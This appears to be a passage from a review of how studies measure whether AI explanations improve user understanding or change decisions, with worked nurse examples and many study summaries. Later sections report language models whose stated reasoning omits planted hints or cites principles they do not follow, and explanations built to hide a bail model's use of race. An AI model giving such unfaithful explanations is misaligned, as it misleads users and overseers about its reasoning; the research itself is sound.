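People who had seen informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones. Their advantage over the group with no explanations was not statistically significant for average error, but it was for the bonus money that participants earned for answers close to the best age. The empty explanations gave no benefit on either measure.

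Despite this difference, the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. On the three "explanatory power" statements, the researchers could show neither that the groups differed nor that they were equal. A researcher relying on these ratings would have had no good evidence that one set of explanations was empty.

However, people who made smaller errors tended to give higher "explanatory power" ratings, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. Shymanski and colleagues think that participants judged the explanations by how well they themselves had done. Alternatively, the people who learned most from the explanations may have both scored better and rated them more highly. Either way, the correlation is too weak for researchers to use the rating in place of the test.

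The experiment differs somewhat from decision support because participants were learning a general skill from a system that was always right. They never had to work out why a model had made a particular prediction or whether to believe it. Still, the experiment shows that people can be equally satisfied with explanations that teach them different amounts. In an earlier study of chess puzzles, the researchers also found that people performed better after informative explanations than after empty ones.

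Each comparison group rules out a different explanation for a good score:

| Another reason for a good score | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Users already know the subject | Test people who have seen neither the model's predictions nor its explanations |
| Users learned from the predictions alone | Test people who saw the same predictions without explanations |
| Users tried harder because there was something to read | Test people who saw empty explanations |
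| Users assumed the model was always right | Include cases in which the model is wrong |

The Social Security experiment included the second and third of these groups. The prediction experiment with the meals included cases in which the AI was wrong, but it had no group without explanations. Suppose nurses predict the readmission model's output correctly 70 per cent of the time from medical knowledge alone, 80 per cent after seeing its past flags, and 84 per cent after seeing the flags with explanations. A study of the last group alone would report 84 per cent, although the explanations added only 4 points.

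### Why researchers still ask

Self-report is inexpensive and doesn't require an answer key. An answer key is easy to write for the readmission formula, but even the developers of a large neural network may not know the right answer to every what-if question. Asking users is also the only way to learn about their experience, such as whether an explanation was confusing or tiring. In the Pavia study, the clinicians who thought aloud often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand. A test of the network's content would not have shown that they were unwilling to read it.

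Experts may also judge explanations better than beginners do. Shymanski and colleagues, whose own participants were almost all beginners, cite some evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from people who know the subject. But medical expertise doesn't require understanding the model, so a doctor may be able to spot a medically absurd explanation and still have no idea whether the model really used the causes it lists.

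Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both reported and tested understanding, to see whether the two match. They also suggest asking for a confidence rating with each question, and analysing the questions separately because some are harder than others. Suppose two nurses are asked whether the model would still flag a patient if the patient didn't have kidney disease, and both wrongly answer no. A nurse who is unsure of her answer may check before she acts, but one who is certain probably won't, so she is more likely to make a bad decision.

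They also recommend testing people before and after they see explanations, to measure how much each person has learned. But the first test can affect the result, since a nurse who has just answered a question about kidney disease will probably look for it on the chart. Researchers can allow for this by giving both tests to a second group that sees the predictions without the explanations. If that group improves just as much, the nurses learned nothing from the explanations that the test could detect.

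## How do studies measure whether explanations change decisions?

Explanation power in the 2025 sense concerns acceptance, so researchers measure it by looking at what people decide. They either compare decisions before and after people see the system's output, or count how often people's final decisions match that output. Tests of understanding cannot measure acceptance, because a nurse could correctly predict everything the readmission model would do and still ignore its flags.

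### Three formulas

Weight of advice works for estimates on a scale. Suppose the readmission software gives each patient's risk as a percentage. A nurse first puts a patient's risk at 40 per cent, the software says 70, and she settles on 61:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) = (61 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.7

She has moved 70 per cent of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she had kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she had adopted the software's.

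The weight doesn't measure how far someone moved. If the advice is 70, a nurse who goes from 65 to 70 has a weight of 1 after moving 5 points, while one who goes from 10 to 40 has a weight of 0.5 after moving 30. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small changes can produce extreme values, so a nurse who goes from 69 to 72 has a weight of 3. If her first estimate is exactly 70, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave the case out.

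For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use one of two rates:

switch rate = cases where the user changes to the system's answer ÷ cases where the user's first answer differs from the system's

agreement rate = cases where the user's final answer matches the system's ÷ all cases

Suppose a nurse assesses 20 patients. Her first answers match the software's for 14 of them, and she switches to the software's answer for 3 of the other 6. Her switch rate is 50 per cent and her agreement rate is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. A colleague whose first answers match for 17 patients, and who never switches, also has an agreement rate of 85 per cent, but the software has not influenced any of his decisions. A practical advantage of the agreement rate is that researchers don't have to ask for a first answer, which people may become attached to once they have given it.

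All three formulas treat right and wrong advice alike, so a high value can include many switches to wrong answers. They also contain no term for the explanation.

### Why a study needs a prediction-only group

The nurse who moved from 40 to 61 per cent saw both a prediction and an explanation, and either could have changed her estimate. To find out how much the explanation contributed, researchers need a second group of nurses who see only the prediction. Suppose these nurses also start at 40 per cent and end at 52 on average. Their weight of advice is (52 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.4, so the explanation accounts for 0.3 of the first nurse's 0.7. Without the second group, researchers would have reported 0.7, more than twice the explanation's effect.

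Other results were also possible for the missing group. If nurses who saw only the prediction had also ended at 61, the explanation would have had no effect. If they had ended at 67, their weight would have been 0.9, and the explanation would have made the nurses who saw it less willing to accept the advice.

Researchers can instead ask the same nurse for her estimate before she sees the prediction, after she sees it, and again after she sees the explanation. This needs fewer people, but it gives her a second chance to revise her estimate, and she might have moved further towards 70 even without the explanation, just by thinking about the patient again.

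An explanation may measurably change users' estimates without changing their decisions. If the ward arranges extra care for patients whose risk is at least 50 per cent, the prediction alone raises the nurse's estimate above the threshold, and the explanation's extra 9 points don't change the decision. If the threshold is 60 per cent, the nurse's estimate reaches it only with those extra points, so the explanation changes the decision.

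Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had already made this three-way comparison in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They randomly chose 50 cases for each of 300 online workers to judge. Half of the workers judged whether people had high incomes, and the other half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Within each half, one group had no AI, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether adding an explanation to a prediction helped. The two that found a benefit used hotel reviews and pictures of food, while the three that found none used tables of facts about people or property.

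On the income task, both groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, there were no significant differences among the three groups. Alufaisan and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful benefit from explanations.

These results are about accuracy, and people could have accepted the AI's advice more often without becoming more accurate. That is unlikely on the income task, where the AI was right about 84 per cent of the time and the workers less often, so following it more would generally have improved their results. On the reoffending task, the AI was right only about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for people working alone. Greater acceptance would have changed accuracy so little there that it could have gone unnoticed.

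Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used the staged design with ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The error fell by 9.2 days in total, including 7.8 days when the predictions were added. The further 1.4-day reduction was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. If the researchers had compared only the first and last stages, they could have credited explainable AI with an improvement that came mostly from the predictions.

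### What the 15 healthcare studies measured

The 15 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues filed under explanation power used more varied measures than the review's summary suggests. An appendix quotes what each one recorded, with one exception:

| What researchers recorded | Studies |
|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 3 |
| Decisions that users changed | 2 |
| Distance between the user's decision and the AI's | 1 |
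| How often users agreed with the system or followed its recommendations | 2 |
| Change in how important users thought each input was | 1 |
| How well the explanatory material met a philosopher's criteria for a good explication | 1 |
| Users' answers to questions | 4 |
| No measure quoted | 1 |

The first two rows fit the 2025 definition best. Panigutti and colleagues ran two of the three weight-of-advice studies, so the three are not fully independent evidence. In one of the two, participants estimated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how likely a patient was to have a heart attack soon. They also rated their confidence before and after the advice, so the researchers could see whether the advice made participants more certain as well as whether it changed their estimates.

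The third study, *The Role of XAI in Advice-Taking from a Clinical Decision Support System* (Du, Antoniadi and colleagues, 2022), compared explanations based on feature contributions with explanations based on examples in a diabetes-related system. Such a comparison can show which kind of explanation leads healthcare practitioners to take more advice, but not whether either kind improves on the prediction alone.

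The two studies that counted changed decisions were by Cabitza and colleagues, on reading X-rays, and by Lee and Chew, on assessing patients' rehabilitation exercises. Lee and Chew counted changes to right and wrong decisions separately, which is more informative than a single switch rate.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also count a study by Tutul and colleagues among the six that measured changed predictions. Its participants judged people's anxiety from their speech, and the quoted measure is the gap between the participant's decision and the AI's. That gap measures agreement with the AI, and participants can agree with it without having changed their minds.

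The review lists four studies under agreement or changed perceptions. Qu and colleagues recorded how often people agreed with a system that categorised medical articles, and Xiao and colleagues recorded how often decisions followed a system's recommendations. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked people how important different risk factors for heart disease were, before and after they saw an explanation. Sovrano and Vitali based their measure on criteria by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an explication to be exact, useful and similar to the idea it clarified. This fourth measure seems misplaced, because a text could meet all of these criteria without anyone accepting a prediction.

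The questionnaires also differ in what they measure. Kovalchuk and colleagues asked people whether the system's interpretations convinced them. Another study by Cabitza and colleagues asked whether a coloured map on an X-ray made the correct diagnosis easier to reach, which is closer to usefulness. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues asked whether an explanation's sentences were truthful and supported by evidence. The review also lists that question under information correctness, although its properties are meant not to overlap. The last questionnaire comes from the evaluation of CORONET. The appendix quotes no measure of explanation power for the remaining study, which is on grading brain tumours.

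An average over these 15 studies would therefore mean very little. The review also doesn't record which of them had a prediction-only group, because its coding scheme covers the users, the model and the explanation but not the comparison conditions. Readers have to check each original paper for this.

### Advice with and without an explanation

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the worked example. The researchers gave healthcare providers advice from a clinical system, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. They measured weight of advice and found that the advice had more impact when it came with an explanation.

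This is direct evidence that an explanation can have power in the 2025 sense, but it does not show what produced the effect. The participants may have found the causes convincing, or they may have trusted a system more simply because it gave reasons. A third condition with an empty explanation, like the one in the Social Security experiment, would help distinguish these possibilities.

CORONET is a tool that helps doctors and nurses decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 23 healthcare professionals and ten invented patients. For the first five patients, participants saw a recommendation and a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar, where a score above 1 meant admission. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a scatterplot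 that placed the patient among earlier ones.

The study used the same participants for its prediction-only and explanation conditions. They all saw the same patients in the same order, with the explanations always in the second half. Any difference between the halves could therefore come from practice, boredom or the particular patients, although the researchers tried to make the two sets of patients equally difficult.

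Participants rated whether each part of the display convinced them to accept or reject the recommendation. Fifteen of the 23 said the SHAP chart did, and 11 said the same of the coloured bar. The parts of the display did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. The coloured bar shows only the score and what it means for admission, so nearly half of the participants found the prediction convincing without any explanation. The healthcare review nevertheless counts the question about the bar as a measure of explanation power.

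Wysocki and colleagues also asked the same questions about satisfaction, trust and understanding after each half. They found no significant change on average, but explanations affected many participants in opposite directions. With explanations, 22 per cent felt more reassured when the tool agreed with them, but 35 per cent felt less reassured. Explanations made the tool more helpful for safe decisions according to 26 per cent of participants, and less helpful according to another 26 per cent.

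The time people took gives some evidence about their behaviour:

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time when the participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Median time when the participant disagreed | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The drop from 48 to 38 seconds for agreement was statistically significant, but the rise from 61 to 84 seconds for disagreement was not. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured people who already agreed and made the others think longer. Practice could explain the faster agreement but not the slower disagreement, which may have been due to chance.

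### Agreement in the strep throat trial

The next study shows that an agreement rate can mislead without the right comparison. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 healthcare providers to diagnose sore throats from photographs and lists of symptoms. Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics, and providers usually can't test for it during a remote appointment.

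Each participant assessed eight patients. For the first four, they saw the Centor score, an established checklist of symptoms that estimates the likelihood of strep. For the other four, they saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI, along with one of three kinds of support. The researchers assigned the kind of support at random:

- figures for how accurate the AI was in general, next to those for a laboratory test
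- a chart of how much features such as redness and pus had contributed to the diagnosis
- photographs of similar throats with the same diagnosis and of others with the opposite one

| Support | Agreement with the advice | Average trust, out of 7 | Patients without strep whom providers would send for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 42% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 45% |
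| AI with feature chart | 63% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with example photographs | 76% | 4.82 | 40% |

Providers agreed significantly more often with all three versions of the AI than with the Centor score. But Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the advice was presented could have affected decisions. The AI's advice was "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave a likelihood of 11 to 17 per cent for patients who had strep and 5 to 10 per cent for those who did not. The researchers treated the higher range as advice to diagnose strep, so a provider who read "11 to 17 per cent" and sensibly concluded that the patient probably didn't have it would have counted as disagreeing.

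The trial had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis alone, so the jump from 42 per cent isn't evidence that the explanations had an effect. The closest substitute is the group shown accuracy figures, which don't explain why the AI reached a particular diagnosis. Compared with that group, agreement was 7 points higher with the photographs and 6 points lower with the feature chart, and neither difference was significant. Agreement was significantly higher with the photographs than with the chart, which shows that the kind of support matters, but not that either kind changed agreement beyond the effect of the diagnosis alone.

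The AI in this trial was a mock-up that was always right, so agreement with it was the same as accuracy, and participants had no chance to reject a mistaken diagnosis.

Providers agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but they reported less trust in two of the AI's three versions. With those two versions, they would also have ordered laboratory tests for significantly more patients without strep. A provider who entered "negative" on the form could be counted as agreeing with the AI while still wanting a test before acting on that diagnosis. Researchers who measure only the diagnosis may therefore overestimate how far people have accepted the AI's advice.

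### Influence and understanding side by side

Most studies measure either influence or understanding. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, measured both for three kinds of explanation. They studied 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic medical centres, using a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

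The researchers told participants that the model had identified each of five synthetic patients as high-risk. For each patient, participants studied a table of 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and ranked the five they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations in random order: feature importance, a counterfactual and a rule. They could revise their ranking after each one. The researchers gauged influence by counting how many measurements changed rank.

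Participants also rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages.

| | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| The explanation increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
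| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Feature importance came first in every row, and its advantages were statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the order of the explanations. When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end, they still reported significantly more influence from feature importance, but its advantages in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

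The influence was small. Swapping two features changes both ranks, so an average of 0.81 rank changes is equivalent to fewer than one swap for every two explanations. The feature-importance charts also showed more features, with an average of 5.6, compared with 3.8 in the counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions in the rules. Brown and colleagues had included the five most important features plus any that appeared in the other two explanations. A longer list gives people more reasons to revise a ranking, which could account for some of the difference.

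This measure of influence also differs from the one in the 2025 definition. Participants ranked the signs of danger after learning that the model had classified the patient as high-risk, but the researchers did not ask whether they accepted that prediction. A nurse might move breathing rate up her list because the chart reminded her of its medical importance, even if she thought the model had overestimated the risk. The study also had no group that reconsidered its ranking without an explanation, so some of the changes may have come from a second look at the patient.

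The results are compatible with the idea that explanations persuade people by helping them understand the model. But they are averages for each kind of explanation, so they don't show whether the clinicians who understood more were also the ones who changed their rankings. The understanding was also self-reported.

### Whether people read the explanation

The causes given in an explanation can't persuade people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but their data suggested that many participants had barely looked at the explanations.

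The analysis covers 283 people who judged whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw information such as grades and debts, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlighting in the table of data, a bar chart or a written text.

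As a test, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who received it, 87 per cent missed it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire. Across the whole data set, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8 per cent of cases.

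This doesn't mean that 87 per cent of people never read explanations, because the hidden test came with the easiest student in the set and the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They also weren't simply clicking through the task, since their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards, and those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time.

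Participants switched to the AI's answer in 42.9 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with them. Compared with no explanation, written explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. Odds are the number of switches for each refusal, so this doesn't mean that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for written explanations is compatible with anything from 2 to 22.

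The figure of 6.5 is for people without experience of AI. Written explanations had a significantly smaller effect on people with some experience, increasing the odds by about 1.8 times in the researchers' model. People were also less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice, so asking for a first choice may itself reduce the influence the researchers observe.

The comparison has a more serious problem. Spillner and colleagues tested the highlighting and prediction-only groups in a first round, using suggestions chosen in advance, and the text and bar chart groups in a second round, using a real model. The groups with the most switching therefore differed from the prediction-only group in more than their explanations. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and it is better evidence about attention than about the exact size of any effect on switching.

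The results also raise a difficulty for the 2025 definition, because people responded differently to three formats that contained the same kind of information about which features mattered. If the formats caused the difference, the selected causes can't fully explain it. Researchers can use a prediction-only group to measure the effect of adding an explanation, but that effect includes the influence of the explanation's wording, layout and mere presence. To isolate the effect of the causes, researchers would have to keep the format the same and change only which causes it shows.

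### What affects how persuasive an explanation is?

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues looked for characteristics of users and explanations that are associated with explanation power. For users, they found only one relevant study, by Tutul and colleagues, on anxiety in speech. Tutul and colleagues found a link with participants' experience in the field, but no significant link with their attitude to AI or their personality. The link with experience is ambiguous because they measured the gap between people's decisions and the AI's. Experienced people may respond differently to explanations, or their own judgements may just be closer to or further from the AI's.

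Other studies have not settled the question. In the CORONET experiment, how convincing people found the display was not significantly related to their knowledge of treating COVID-19 in cancer patients or their expectations of such tools. Brown and colleagues found no significant effect of profession, age, gender or initial trust on how much clinicians changed their rankings. The patient and the order of the explanations did affect the rankings, with later explanations causing fewer changes. Spillner and colleagues found an effect of experience with AI, which is different from experience in the field.

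The review reports that explanation power is linked to how expected the information is and how well its structure helps users navigate it. Both links are plausible. A nurse may more readily accept a flag that cites kidney disease, which she already associates with readmission, than one that cites the patient's postcode. She may also accept a flag more readily when the main reason is at the top of the screen. But only four papers support the five links the review lists for explanation power.

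The review's standard for a link was also fairly low. A quantitative study had to find a significant correlation, but in a qualitative study the researchers only had to say that one property affected another, as Qu and colleagues did when they mentioned certainty. The review does not report how strong the links with explanation power were, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to improve a chart's structure or its content.

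Small samples make it harder to judge whether explanations change decisions. The 82 studies in the review had 34.5 participants on average, and the purely quantitative ones had between 3 and 223. The authors consider the many studies with 16 participants or fewer too small for meaningful conclusions, and recommend thorough interviews when researchers can recruit only a few people.

To detect what an explanation added, a study needs enough participants as well as a prediction-only group. In the worked example, suppose the explanation really adds 0.3 to the weight of advice, and individual nurses' weights typically differ from their group's average by about 0.4. With 10 nurses in each group, a study that found exactly 0.3 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.68, so the researchers could not rule out that the explanation had no effect. With 50 nurses in each group,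 the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.46, which excludes zero.

### Reliance or explanation power?

Researchers don't agree on what to call these measurements. Tutul and colleagues use "behavioural trust" for how close people's decisions are to the AI's. Spillner and colleagues also interpret switching as a sign of trust. Brown and colleagues call changes in ranking "influence", and Nicolson and colleagues write about "appropriate reliance".

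In their review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use "reliance" only for willingness to hand over control, and they found only two studies of it. In one, Chen and colleagues asked eye specialists whether they would give the system power over decisions. In the other, participants said they should not rely on the system completely, and worried about who would be responsible if they followed it and the patient had a bad outcome. Two more studies, including one by Tutul and colleagues, are presented as measuring reliance, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classify both under explanation power.

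This distinction matters because two nurses can have the same switch rate even if only one keeps control of the decision. One reads the explanation, checks it against the patient's record and revises her estimate, while the other accepts every flag unread. Calling both cases reliance would hide that difference. The paper also argues that reliance develops through repeated use, whereas most healthcare studies test a prototype only once.

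When a study has no prediction-only group, the term "explanation power" can mislead because it implies that the explanation caused a change that may have come from the prediction. "Reliance", in the broad sense of following the system, is safer because it doesn't specify the cause.

The terms would be clearer if researchers used "reliance" for how far people follow the whole system and "explanation power" only for the part the explanation adds. For the nurse who ended at 61 per cent, reliance would be 0.7 and explanation power 0.3.

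## Can an explanation persuade without conveying the model's reasons?

Yes, and researchers have demonstrated this in several ways. Weight of advice, which measures how far a user's estimate moves toward the model's, can't detect it, because a false reason can change a nurse's estimate as much as a true one. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know something the user doesn't, such as whether the displayed reasons are false or the advice is wrong.

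### A biased model with a respectable explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The model was meant to help judges with bail decisions by predicting which defendants would flee or commit another crime. In an earlier survey, students had said it was most important for such a model to leave out race and gender and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built the model to use race and gender and to leave out previous jail terms and missed court dates.

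Each student saw one randomly chosen set of if-then rules, either the model's real rules or one of three explanations of the model.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
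| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model for more than 97 per cent of the defendants in a test set. Other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender, so rules based on those facts can reproduce most of the model's predictions. An explanation can therefore match nearly all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them.

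Students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the third explanation as after seeing the real rules. Every group saw some rules, so this figure doesn't measure how much the explanation increased trust compared with no explanation. Each group also had only about ten students, so one or two people could account for the gap between 70 and 88 per cent. But the gap between students who saw race and gender in the rules and those who didn't is too large to dismiss. The reasons students gave for their answers also depended mainly on whether those two features appeared. The effect occurred even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

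These displays rank in opposite orders under the two definitions of explanation power. Nearly everyone who saw the real rules, which conveyed the model's reasons, rejected the model, while nearly everyone accepted it when the third explanation hid the reasons that mattered most to the students. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the students judged a whole model and the 2025 definition concerns a single prediction.

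Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was very small, and exploring a model this way protects users only if they think to ask about the right feature.

### Advice that is right and advice that is wrong

The bail study had no individual decisions, so it can't show whether persuasive explanations make people's decisions worse. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 recruits. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

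The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions. If the AI had been much better than the participants, anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood it.

One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For most review groups, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

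Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. People without any AI were right 82 per cent of the time.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have seen those mistakes and become more cautious.

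The logic questions provide the best evidence that an explanation can persuade without conveying the model's reasons. The researchers found no automated method that could explain the AI's answers to these questions, so they shortened explanations from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options themselves. These arguments were not based on how the AI chose its answers, but they still drew people towards its wrong ones.

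Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked, 42 per cent of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5 per cent described using them to test the AI's reasoning. Another 9 per cent used the highlighting to read faster.

### Good advice with a bad explanation

Explanations can also push people away from correct advice. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were correct, seven with a good explanation and six with one that supported the answer for an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers" because the other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation described them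 as colours.

Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one (standardised effect size 0.51). A randomly chosen score with good explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading ones 79 per cent of the time. The effect was largest for the weakest students.

Each puzzle came with the same explanation for every student, so differences between the puzzles could have affected the result. But the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would tend to hide the effect. Students could also have checked many of the answers without relying on the explanation.

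The cause of the effect is less clear. Cabitza and colleagues propose that a poor explanation makes people wary of the advice it accompanies. Wary students would probably have felt less sure of their answers, yet the students' confidence did not fall significantly. The researchers conclude that students hadn't noticed anything wrong with the explanations, but a study of 22 people could easily miss a moderate drop in confidence.

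The result means that an explanation can have a negative effect on users, in the 2025 sense of explanation power. The students rejected good advice because of an argument about flowers and colours that contained no information about how any model had reached its answer.

### Feeling that the AI is transparent

An explanation might also persuade people indirectly, by making the whole system seem open and competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in an experiment where 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made a first choice, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. About half also saw a SHAP chart. The researchers had tampered with the model's inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

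Over the twelve cars, the average participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so consulting the AI did more harm than good. People who saw the charts rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. People who rated it as more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers estimated the size of each link:

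| Link between perceived transparency and switching from right to wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. Explanations should have this direct effect, but the indirect effects through trust and responsibility outweighed it.

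The researchers decided who saw a chart but not who found the AI transparent, so a general liking for AI could account for the links, as in Rehman's survey. The charts had little measurable effect. Their estimated effect on perceived transparency was 0.192, and multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives only about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing a chart and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The results therefore link over-reliance much more firmly to the impression of transparency than to the charts.

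### When a language model explains itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually justify their answers without being asked. These justifications may not describe how the model reached its answers, even when they are fluent and look as if they do.

Researchers often use a version of the inserted-words test in which they plant a hint favouring one of the options and check whether the explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing before answering. The corresponding DeepSeek model without this training described the influence only 7 per cent of the time.

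Newer tests show that faithfulness varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026), by Young, found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 models that anyone can download, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same model can also acknowledge some influences far more often than others. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions with no planted hints.

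Whether such explanations are good enough for a user depends on what she can learn from them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models using questions about health, business and ethics. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

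gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20 per cent. The models in the study had gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Each model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that its explanations contained some information about it that other models could not supply.

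However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the first explanation would have predicted that it would again choose not to swerve.

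This is encouraging evidence for explanation power in the 2023 sense, although the readers were programs. Users also can't easily look up how faithful a particular model is. As of November 2026, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently.

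### What fluent explanations do to users

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their score was how often they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. With the models' usual explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information those probabilities held about whether an answer was right.

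In one study, longer explanations made people more confident in models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. Their average score for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the finding about length concerns how people read, which is less likely to have changed.

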